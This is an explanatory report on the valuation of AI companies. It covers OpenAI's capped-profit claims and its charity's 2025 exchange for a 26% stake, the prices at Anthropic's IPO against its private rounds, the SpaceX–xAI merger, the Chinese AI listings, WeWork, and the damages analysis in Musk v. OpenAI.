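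Levine offered the $272 billion only as an illustration, though Mowshowitz later quoted it as Levine's estimate of the cap in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025). It turned out to be close. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed $275 billion to pay every capped claim in full (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026). The match is partly luck, because Microsoft's real target was a third lower than Levine assumed, and the other holders' claims must have made up the difference.

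With Levine's cap, each holder's percentage depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns:

| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 71% | 29% | under 1% |
| $157 billion | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 1% | 97% |

The cap reversed the usual bargaining over a company's value, in which investors want to hear that profits will be enormous. When OpenAI and Microsoft began negotiating how many ordinary shares should replace Microsoft's capped claim, Levine pointed out that Microsoft's bankers had reason to predict modest profits, which would entitle Microsoft to as much as 75% of the stock. OpenAI's bankers had reason to predict enormous profits and offer perhaps 10%.

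Microsoft's eventual 27% stake, at about $135 billion, was already worth more than the $92 billion target in the 2023 memo, and the new shares had no cap on profits.

### The charity's claim in two invented cases

Suppose OpenAI has a 60% chance of never making a profit, a 30% chance of making $500 billion in total and a 10% chance of making $10 trillion. The cap is $272 billion, and the charity's small share below the cap is left out. On average, the charity then receives:

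30% × ($500 billion − $272 billion) + 10% × ($10,000 billion − $272 billion) = $1,041 billion

OpenAI's expected profit across the three outcomes is $1,150 billion, of which the charity owns about 90%. If OpenAI instead had a 60% chance of no profit and a 40% chance of $250 billion, profits would never reach the cap, and the charity would own none of them.

When OpenAI exchanged its old ownership claims for new ones in October 2025, the charity received 26% of the shares. Here is what it would get in each case:

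| Invented case | Average profit | Charity's claim above the cap | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% nothing, 30% $500 billion, 10% $10 trillion | $1,150 billion | $1,041 billion | $299 billion |
| 60% nothing, 40% $250 billion | $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |

The charity loses more than $700 billion from the exchange in the first case and gains $26 billion in the second. The comparison leaves out a warrant that would give the charity extra shares if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, which could reduce the loss in the first case.

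A slightly more optimistic assumption is enough to move from one case to the other. If the second case also had a 0.4% chance of a $10 trillion outcome, taken out of the 40% chance of $250 billion, the claim above the cap would be worth more than 26% of the shares. People who disagree about what the charity gave up therefore disagree mostly about whether an outcome of that size has a tiny chance or none.

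The charity's claim behaved like an option on the whole company. If OpenAI were certain to make exactly $272 billion, the claim would be worth nothing. If it had equal chances of making nothing and $544 billion, its average profit would be the same, but the charity would receive $136 billion on average. All of that would come from the capped holders, who would receive $272 billion in the good case, the same as if the profit were certain, and nothing in the bad case.

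### A cap that grew

The 20% yearly increase in the caps moved value from the charity back to investors. Microsoft's $92 billion target would have doubled in four years. At the same rate, all $275 billion of capped claims would reach $570 billion after four years and $1.7 trillion after ten. OpenAI is still making large losses, so investors might well have waited ten years. In the first invented case, paying out after ten years would leave the charity with nothing from the $500 billion outcome and $8.3 trillion from the $10 trillion one. Its share of expected profits would fall from about 90% to 72%.

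Under a fixed cap, delay hurts investors, because $92 billion in ten years is worth far less than $92 billion today. A cap that grows 20% a year outpaces the 15% return that investors might demand, so delay would not hurt them as long as the profits eventually came.

Schizer also objected to the charity's place below the cap. The 2023 agreement gave it a claim of $6.08 billion there, based on intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. Microsoft's claim was 15 times as large. According to Local News Matters, John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. In remarks quoted in techyes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026), he also argued that without outside investors the charity would own a larger share of a much smaller company.

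Coates is surely right that the charity could not have built ChatGPT on donations alone, but that does not establish how large investors' caps had to be. Schizer's comparison is also incomplete, because the charity's main claim was to profits above the cap. The $6.08 billion would matter very little in the first invented case, but a great deal in the second, where it is nearly all the charity could hope to receive.

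### What a quoted valuation meant

OpenAI raised money in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Multiplying a share price by the number of shares makes little sense when investors' claims have different caps and are paid in a set order. In the first hypothetical case, OpenAI's average profit is $1,150 billion, but only $109 billion of it goes to investors and employees, so a figure for "the company" could mean either number.

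Levine treated the $157 billion as a rough estimate of all the profit available to OpenAI's owners and applied the order of payments to it, which gave Microsoft about $81 billion. He called the calculation crude. Its largest error comes from applying the order of payments to a single average instead of to each possible outcome. If the $157 billion represented a one-in-ten chance of $1.57 trillion and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing, Microsoft's claim would average about $14 billion and the charity's about $130 billion.

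The $157 billion valuation was also based on a corporate structure that OpenAI did not yet have. Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported, while the round was still under negotiation, that the price depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap. Its sources expected the round to take the form of convertible notes. The $157 billion is therefore not the price of a capped claim, and it should not be applied to the claims of earlier investors.

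By the October 2025 exchange, the valuation clearly covered every owner's stake. Mowshowitz first thought the $500 billion excluded the charity's share, then corrected himself. OpenAI described Microsoft's $135 billion stake as roughly 27% of the company, counting employees, investors and the charity as owners, which gives a total of about $500 billion. All these owners now hold the same kind of stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

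### Why new investors wanted the caps gone

Wccftech's *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors* quotes an OpenAI investor who told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that there was talk of a more traditional investment "so we’re not capped on our upside". The invented company in the previous section was worth $979 billion to an investor who wanted 15% a year, mostly because of a 10% chance of a $30 trillion outcome. With a cap of ten times the money invested, the same investor could pay only about $315 billion. The drop is so large because a lower price also lowers the cap, which lowers the price again.

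A second problem was Microsoft's existing right to future profits. *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits*, by Holmes, Drew and Koehn, reports that some investors in the 2024 round hoped Microsoft would give up part of this right because it reduced the value of their own shares. Microsoft could veto any change to it. Levine adds that every future buyer would have had to value Microsoft's odd claim before they could value what remained.

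Investors in the 2024 and early 2025 rounds reportedly backed their demands with a right to reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not restructure by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In May 2025 OpenAI said that its charity would stay in control but that ordinary stock would replace the profit-sharing units. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati report in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means* that OpenAI considered this enough to meet its commitment to its investors, including SoftBank and Thrive Capital.

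Altman justified removing the cap by arguing that it had suited a world with one dominant developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but not a world with many. If competition keeps profits down, the charity gives up little. Obsolete replied that if the caps were irrelevant, investors would have had no reason to fight them. Dislike of the caps' complexity seems unlikely to explain the whole fight, given how much a cap can lower the price of a stake. Stronger competition makes very large profits less likely, but even a small chance of them gives the charity's claim to profits above the cap considerable value.

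### Could OpenAI have freed only the new money?

Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused to buy capped shares, but he argues that this did not justify removing the caps on money OpenAI had already received, which he says gave past investors "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing". Levine had written a year earlier that OpenAI could legally become an ordinary for-profit company and still leave Microsoft with its unusual profit rights.

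In such a deal, the old claims would have kept their caps, and new investors would have bought uncapped shares in whatever was left after those claims were paid. The charity would have raised the money by selling part of its own claim and kept the rest. But the new investors would have been paid only after at least $275 billion of older claims, most or all of them growing by 20% a year. In the second invented case, they would get nothing. They would therefore have demanded a much lower price or the right to be paid before the older investors, and being paid before Microsoft would probably have required Microsoft's consent.

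Mowshowitz also doubted that investors would have asked for refunds, since they had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion and the company was by then valued at $500 billion. (The same argument applies to SoftBank, which invested at a $300 billion valuation in 2025.) But the $500 billion valuation probably assumed that the caps would be removed. If OpenAI had kept them, the valuation could have fallen far enough to make a refund attractive.

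In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing as part of the same deal, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Other early investors made no comparable public concession. OpenAI could perhaps have offered Microsoft a higher cap instead of uncapped shares, which would have left the charity with any profits above that cap.

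## How close did private valuations come to the price on the stock market?

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 allowed the first direct comparison between an American AI company's private and public prices. Up to 4 December, every trade in its shares was at least 25% above the price in May's funding round. Other AI companies that listed in 2026 also listed above their last private price. But companies that expect a bad price, like the office company WeWork in 2019, tend not to list.

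### Anthropic's price per share

It is safest to compare the price of one share, because a company's valuation also rises when it issues new ones. Forge gives the main price in the May round as $589.01. Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so May's price is equivalent to $58.90 now. (About $5.5 billion of the $65 billion round bought shares far more cheaply, at the prices at which Amazon's old loans convert.)

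The offer price of $83 was 41% above the May price of $58.90. The valuation of the whole company rose 54%, from $965 billion to $1.49 trillion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), because the number of shares also grew. Both valuations are fully diluted, and dividing each by its share price gives about 16.4 billion shares in May and 18 billion in November. Anthropic sold roughly 1.3 billion of the extra shares in the listing and to its suppliers, and most of the rest probably went to staff.

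The table applies both share counts to each price. The basic count is about 13.4 billion shares.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Change from May | Basic valuation | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May, funding round | $58.90 | none | not stated | $0.97 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | +41% | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 | +89% | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
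| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +65% | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | +25% | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +81% | $1.43 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +105% | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

Press reports switched between the two counts, sometimes on the same day. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the opening trade, a figure that only the fully diluted count can produce. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the basic count. A reader of both could think Anthropic had lost a third of its value by the evening, although the share price had fallen 13%.

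Later reports mostly used the basic share count. 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave a valuation of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies 13.2 billion shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calculated an intermediate count of 15.9 billion, including staff options and stock units but not the shares that Amazon can get for its loans.

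### Was the May price too low?

The $83 offer price is a poor test of May's price, because Anthropic and its banks negotiated it too. Dina reports that orders had reached almost seven times the shares on offer. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company raised the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and still priced it above the advertised range. Anthropic eventually sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public, which would have raised about $15.6 billion more at the first day's closing price. Companies often accept a gap like this, since a price that is slightly too high can spoil the whole sale.

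The trading price is a better test, but it moved a great deal. It rose 68% in nine days, from $73.85 on 25 November to $124.17 on 4 December. On 30 November alone the shares gained 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The day's gain added nearly $200 billion to the basic valuation, three times what the company had raised in May. The 4 December record lasted only minutes, and by 9:47 in New York the price had fallen to $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

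快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the average price paid since the listing, weighted by the number of shares traded, at about $96. That is 63% above May's price.

Anthropic was also a bigger business by then. Its annualised revenue rose 72%, from $47 billion in May to about $81 billion at the end of October. At $96 a share, the fully diluted valuation was about 21 times revenue, and investors in May had paid 20.5 times. On that measure the private price was very close to the public one, and May's investors did well mainly because revenue grew so fast. But they presumably expected some of that growth and paid for it. Their shares were also harder to sell, which normally lowers the price.

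Some backers predicted in August that Anthropic would list at $2 trillion. The offer price was 25% below that figure, the opening trade reached it, and the close on 3 December was 9% above it. These backers already owned shares, so they stood to gain if others believed them. The market also fell after their prediction. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had lost 13% since early October, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed.

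### A price set by 8% of the shares

The public bought only a small part of Anthropic. The initial sale of 980 million shares was about 7% of the basic share count, and the banks' option to buy 147 million more took that to just over 8%. 快科技 cites analysts who attribute some of the price swings to this small supply. About 2.3 billion shares changed hands in the first two weeks, or about two trades for each share on offer.

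Employees and early investors usually agree to hold their shares for some months after a listing. Some at Anthropic could sell sooner, as its finance chief did, but most of the company's shares have not yet come to market. When they do, the price could fall even if the business has not changed.

A small supply of shares also makes it harder to bet against them, because doing so normally requires borrowing shares first. Some people did think the price was too high. Constantin mentions that the research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. The company had $131 billion in cash at the time, so that estimate puts almost no value on the business itself. The estimate is extreme, but Anthropic's $900 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments make it less absurd than it sounds.

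A takeover also cannot correct Anthropic's share price if it is too low. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a bidder who thought the company was undervalued could not buy control of it on the exchange.

### SpaceX and the price of xAI

xAI never got a stock market price of its own. In February 2026 SpaceX bought it with newly issued SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies. Each xAI share, priced at $75.46, became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, priced at $526.59.

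In a deal paid entirely in shares, the ratio between the two valuations matters more than the dollar figures. xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company, and would have received the same share if both valuations had been halved. Suppose SpaceX really was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $100 billion. xAI's owners would then hold $220 billion of a $1.1 trillion company, and the extra $120 billion would come from SpaceX's other shareholders.

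A buyer and seller with separate owners would bargain hard over that ratio. Musk had large stakes in both companies, so if the ratio was bad for one, he would have gained through the other much of what he lost. Shareholders who owned only SpaceX had no such protection.

Some outside evidence supports the $250 billion valuation. A month earlier, xAI had raised $20 billion at a reported valuation of about $230 billion, 8% less. But the investors included Nvidia, which sells xAI its chips, and Tesla, which Musk also runs. SpaceX's own price had less support, since it was 25% above the $421 a share that buyers had paid in a secondary sale in December. The deal was also xAI's second merger with another of Musk's companies. In March 2025 it had bought his social network, X, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt.

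SpaceX listed on 12 June at $135 a share, valuing it at $1.77 trillion. That works out to 13.1 billion shares, up from about 2.4 billion at the merger, which roughly fits a five-for-one split followed by the sale of new shares. If so, the split-adjusted merger price was about $105, and the offer price was 28% higher. Constantin reports that the shares closed their first day up 19%, at about $161.

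SpaceX's gain over the merger price may have lasted less than two months. Its shares fell nearly 13% soon after the market opened on 5 August, cutting its market value by $210 billion, according to a 每日经济新闻 headline. The company was therefore worth about $1.6 trillion before the fall and $1.4 trillion after it. The lower value is roughly $107 a share, about what the merger assumed in February.

SpaceX's market value can't confirm what xAI was worth, because investors could value the whole company at $1.4 trillion whether they thought xAI's part was worth $250 billion or close to nothing.

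### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Two Chinese AI developers went public before any of the American ones. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, known for its video and companion apps, followed a day later.

| Company | Last private valuation | Valuation at the offer price | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | about $3.5 billion | about $6.6 billion | +13% |
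| MiniMax | about $4.2 billion | about $6.5 billion | +109% |

Each listing raised only about $0.6 billion in new money, so that money accounts for little of the rise from the private valuation. Within six weeks, both companies' shares had traded at more than five times their offer prices.

The bankers had valued both companies almost equally in the same week, but the market price differed from their valuation by 13% for one and 109% for the other. Neither company's business can have changed enough in six weeks to justify a fivefold rise. Each had sold less than a tenth of its shares, and investors in Hong Kong had few other ways to buy shares in a company that mainly builds AI models, so scarcity probably explains much of the rise. Both companies are also tiny next to Anthropic. A few billion dollars of buying can move the price of a $6 billion company a long way, but would barely affect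 the price of a $1 trillion one.

### How far funds disagree before a listing

US mutual funds, which pool ordinary savers' money, sometimes buy shares in private companies. They regularly publish the value of their holdings, so outsiders can compare how different funds price the same share.

Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) used these records in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* and found that fund companies often reported different values for the same security on the same date. Funds changed their values only about once every two and a half quarters on average, and changed them sharply when the private company raised money again.

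A fund that bought Anthropic shares in May and did not revalue them would have kept them on its books at $58.90 each until the listing, then recorded a 65% gain in a day. A fund that instead followed the brokers' July quote of $1.2 trillion, or about $73 a share, would have recorded a 33% gain.

A fund that values private shares at an old price can cost its savers money. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of assets, including $50 million of shares in a private company, and a new funding round is about to double the price of those shares. The fund will then be worth 5% more. Anyone who buys into it the day before gets part of that gain at the expense of existing savers. Agarwal and colleagues found that such jumps made funds' returns after funding rounds partly predictable.

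### WeWork

WeWork rented office buildings on long leases, refitted them and let desks by the month. In January 2019 SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. That August WeWork published its accounts to list on the stock market, and they showed a loss of $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion in 2018. Within weeks its bankers were discussing valuations of $15 billion or less. Its founder, Adam Neumann, resigned as chief executive, and the company withdrew the listing at the end of September. SoftBank rescued it in October at a valuation of about $8 billion.

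One investor, SoftBank, had supported much of WeWork's private price. It had led the recent rounds, and each new round raised the value of the shares it already owned. No one else had to accept the $47 billion valuation until WeWork tried to sell shares to the public.

Like today's AI companies, WeWork had also promised to spend far more than its customers had promised to pay. It owed $47 billion in future rent, about 15 times its annualised revenue in the first half of 2019. Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments is about 11 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic is otherwise in much better shape. It brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, its revenue was growing many times faster than WeWork's, and its price held up after it published its accounts.

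The stock market did not value WeWork well either. The company eventually listed at about $9 billion in October 2021, by merging with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

### The listings that did not happen

A comparison of companies' last private prices with their IPO prices would leave out WeWork's $47 billion private valuation, because its planned 2019 IPO never took place. It would also leave out any company that postpones its IPO because demand is weak, so private valuations would look more conservative than they were.

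Suppose ten companies each raise money at a valuation of $100 billion. A year later, five are worth $150 billion and five are worth $50 billion, so the private price was right on average. If only the five worth $150 billion go public, private investors will appear to have underpaid by a third every time.

SpaceX, Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax chose to list, while OpenAI chose to wait. OpenAI's investors pushed down its asking price in the same autumn that Anthropic sold shares above its own May price. SoftBank, which set WeWork's last private price, is among the largest buyers of OpenAI's shares.

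## Did OpenAI's charity get a fair price for what it gave up?

A charity has no owners, so nobody may keep its assets for themselves. Its directors can sell or exchange those assets, but when the buyers are private, the charity must get at least fair market value. Anything less amounts to a gift from the public to the buyers. The rule comes partly from state law, which requires directors to use a charity's property for its stated purpose, and partly from federal tax law, which forbids a charity from enriching its insiders.

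Shareholders can sue directors who sell a company too cheaply, but the people a charity serves usually can't sue its directors, so US states rely mainly on their attorneys general to do it. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and for OpenAI those are "all of humanity". The charity also holds assets in California, whose attorney general has a duty to protect them.

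The best-known precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public. Blue Cross argued at first that it owed the public nothing because it was still a nonprofit, but state officials and consumer groups disagreed. In 1996 it transferred the value of its business, about $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares, to two new health foundations.

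That price was fairly easy to check because WellPoint's shares already traded on a stock exchange. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, held a claim on profits above the caps, and nobody had ever bought or sold such a claim.

### From the 2024 plan to Musk's bid

In September 2024 news broke that Sam Altman planned to take control of OpenAI away from the charity's board. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. The Markup (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice wrote to the company on 6 December, saying its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asking what they were worth. That month OpenAI proposed separating the business from the charity, and the charity would have given up both its claim on profits and its power to run the company.

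Two months later, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, with a deadline of 10 May (Mathews 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). They based the figure on OpenAI's past results and whatever projections they could get, and left the final price open to negotiation. OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

The bid was about 37% of the $260 billion pre-money valuation at which OpenAI sold shares the following month. The charity later settled for 26% of the company. If 26% was the right price for its claim on profits alone, that claim was worth about $68 billion in early 2025, and Musk's group was offering some $30 billion more, or about 11% of the company's value, presumably for control. But if the claim on profits was worth more than the $97 billion bid, the bid was too low even if control was worth nothing. The bid was a single price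 for both, so it doesn't show which of these is true.

Musk also had other motives for bidding. He owned a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, called the offer a sham. But a rival's money is worth as much as anyone else's, and directors who wanted to hand over control for less than $97 billion would have had to explain why.

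OpenAI countersued Musk that April, denying that the nonprofit would "convert" into a for-profit because the charity would continue to exist and be among the best-resourced in history (OpenAI, 2025). That could be true even if the charity sold its assets too cheaply. A foundation that received $50 billion for assets worth $100 billion would still be very rich.

In May, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Ten days later, it wrote to California in reply to a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, which had asked the state to value the charity's assets properly and give them to independent charities. OpenAI argued that because control wasn't changing hands, the charity needed no payment for it, and what Musk would have paid for it was irrelevant. The group had cited the health conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI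 answered that those cases relied on a law about health facilities. It also said that it was reorganising only its for-profit subsidiary, an argument close to the one Blue Cross had tried.

### The exchange of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The charity received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation, and a warrant for more if the share price rises far enough. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so.

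The charity also holds a separate class of shares, Class N. While it keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create any other shares with a vote on directors. The charity would keep this control even if new share issues cut its stake from 26% to 10%.

A safety committee of the charity's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The company must also provide the charity with staff and technology for free, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the charity's board decides.

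### What the attorneys general checked

Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis "to fully analyze the proposed transaction". One of her three stated aims was to treat the charity fairly, in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement lists the promises she obtained about control and safety, but it includes no conclusion from Moelis and no estimate of what the charity's old claim was worth.

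California's conclusion is more explicit about money. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object, including one that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the charity. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, added that he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him and knew of no facts to the contrary. He had advisers during the review, but the memorandum gives no figure from them either.

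The phrase "financial point of view" is standard in fairness opinions, the letters that banks write for company boards before a takeover. The bank normally certifies that the price falls within a reasonable range, so a seller could get a favorable opinion and still have missed a much better deal.

Neither the two states nor OpenAI published a valuation of the charity's old claim, its control or its warrant. Transformer noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. OpenAI's letter to California mentions an independent valuation of the assets that the charity transferred to the business in 2019, but gives no figures. To check the 26%, an outsider would need OpenAI's profit forecasts, the probability of each and the terms of every capped claim. Only the terms have come out in any detail, mostly through Musk's lawsuit.

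Fair market value also assumes a buyer and a seller with separate interests. The charity's directors approved the exchange unanimously, and all of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, then sat on the company's board as well. This overlap makes the missing valuations matter more, though it doesn't prove that the directors accepted a bad price. Only the attorneys general and their advisers bargained for the charity without having a role in the business.

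### How much the critics think the charity lost

Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a plausible case could be made for over $500 billion. At OpenAI's last valuation of $500 billion, the charity's remaining 26% is worth $130 billion, so a loss of $250 billion means it had owned $380 billion, or 76% of the company, before the exchange. Because the charity still has a stake, a loss of $500 billion is possible only if OpenAI was worth much more than its last valuation. Mowshowitz had in mind a listing at $1 trillion, at which the charity's stake would have fallen from $760 billion to $260 billion.

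Transformer reports that he also used a lower figure a week before the exchange, when he argued that a fair deal would leave the charity with over 50% of the shares. At exactly 50%, the charity's loss would be $120 billion.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used OpenAI's own forecasts to estimate the charity's loss at "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. OpenAI talked about profits larger than any company had ever made when it wanted to show that investors would not take everything. That makes it awkward to treat the same profits as too unlikely to be worth much when the charity gives them up.

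Mowshowitz quotes an extreme estimate by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of the transition to AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the charity. Mowshowitz calls the number "deeply silly", but he still thinks most of the money OpenAI could ever make lies in futures where it earns more than $1 trillion.

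The $500 billion valuation allows a rough test of these claims. Suppose it was the average of OpenAI's possible lifetime profits, in today's money. Holders of capped claims would be paid first, up to $275 billion. Investors who joined in 2024 and 2025 had bought about 17% of the company, or $85 billion. The charity owned the rest, and the value of its share depends on how profits vary across the outcomes that average $500 billion. The last column assumes that OpenAI pays out only after ten years, that all the caps grow by 20% a year until then, and that investors want a return of 15% a year.

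| Possible profits, averaging $500 billion | Charity's claim with fixed caps | Charity's claim with growing caps, paid after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be $500 billion | $140 billion | about $0 |
| Even chance of $1 trillion or nothing | $278 billion | $205 billion |
| One-in-ten chance of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $388 billion | $373 billion |

The charity received $130 billion. That is about right if OpenAI's profits were certain, and generous if they were certain but distant. It is less than half the fixed-cap figure in the second row and about a third of either figure in the last row. Hardly anyone who buys shares in a frontier AI company thinks its profits are certain, so on this evidence alone the critics have the stronger case.

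### What the charity got in return

The argument that the price was fair starts from the $500 billion valuation, which already assumed the exchange would happen. In its letter to California, OpenAI said that many potential investors had stayed out of its recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure. If OpenAI had been short of money for computing, it would have been worth less, and so would the charity's claim.

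By the same rough test, with fixed caps and an even chance of success or nothing, the charity came out ahead if OpenAI would have been worth less than about $320 billion without the exchange. That is believable, since investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and could ask for much of their money back if the structure stayed the same. If OpenAI's value came from a one-in-ten chance of enormous profits, the break-even point falls to about $190 billion. A loss of more than 60% of OpenAI's value from keeping the caps is much less believable, especially if OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors only.

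The charity also gave up a claim with no payment date in return for ordinary shares. OpenAI had told its early investors that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash, so the charity, which would be paid last, might have waited decades. It can sell the shares, at least once OpenAI has listed, and so start giving money away much sooner. A seller who needs cash may reasonably accept a discount for that. But this charity may not have needed cash so badly, because its stated purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and the old claim would have paid most if AGI arrived and made OpenAI rich.

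Fortune reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has pointed out that the charity's shares will be worth more as the company succeeds, which is true of any share. Under the old arrangement, the charity's percentage would also have risen with success. The warrant replaces only part of that increase, and the public can't calculate how much.

### The price of control

Officials in both states stressed that the charity had kept control. This was a large gain over the 2024 plan, and Mowshowitz, who thought the money badly inadequate, called the control terms about as good as one could hope for. But the charity already had control before the exchange, so keeping it can't count as payment for giving up profits. Mowshowitz compares the result to a mugging in which the mugger demands all of someone's money and settles for half.

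If the charity lost some control, that matters to the price. Investors in the capped-profit company had accepted that the mission came first, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation makes an exception for safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission. On everything else, such as how much to charge for ChatGPT or how much research to give away, directors now have to consider shareholders' interests, which was not required before.

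Nobody has publicly estimated what that change was worth. On one reading of Musk's bid, full control was worth 11% of OpenAI. That would be about $55 billion at the October valuation, so losing a tenth of that control would have cost the charity $5.5 billion. Losing the profits above the caps could easily have cost it twenty times as much.

Some critics think the charity's control was never worth much, because its board never used it against the business. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called that control "illusory". Public Citizen had already urged both attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and put the value of its assets to charitable use, much as Blue Cross had done. Experts and advocates quoted by LAist also doubted that the charity's control would be more than nominal. If they are right and the charity was never going to use its control, it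 should have sold it for whatever a buyer would pay, and Musk's bid suggests that there was at least one buyer.

Someone who worries about unsafe AI could reasonably prefer the opposite, because a board that can halt a dangerous release may be worth far more to them than $55 billion. Fair market value cannot reflect that, because a commercial buyer would pay for control in order to make money from it. Mowshowitz accepts that the control terms could matter more than the charity's share of profits if the board uses them wisely, but he worries that a charity that has given up financial rights will find it easier to give up control later. The board can surrender its Class N shares, but it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

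### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. The federal court ruled that he had no standing to sue on the charity's behalf, and California's attorney general refused to let him sue in the state's name, so he could only argue that OpenAI had wronged him as a donor. By early 2026, four claims against OpenAI were heading for trial, including breach of charitable trust, as was a claim that Microsoft had helped with that breach.

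Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated what OpenAI had wrongly gained from Musk's contributions with a short formula, which OpenAI (2026) described in a court filing:

wrongful gain = value of the for-profit company × charity's share of it × part of the charity's value due to Musk

Wazzan set the last term at 50% to 75%. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) reports his results as $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft, for a total of $79 billion to $134 billion. Dividing the low OpenAI figure by 50% and the high one by 75% puts the charity's value at $131 billion to $146 billion. Because $131 billion is almost exactly 26% of $500 billion, Wazzan seems to have started from the stake the charity had just received. If so, his estimate can't show whether 26% was too little.

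According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the 50% to 75% range came from four factors:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI had received before he left its board in 2018
- the stake he would have had under a 2017 proposal by the founders
- his current stake in xAI
- his help other than money

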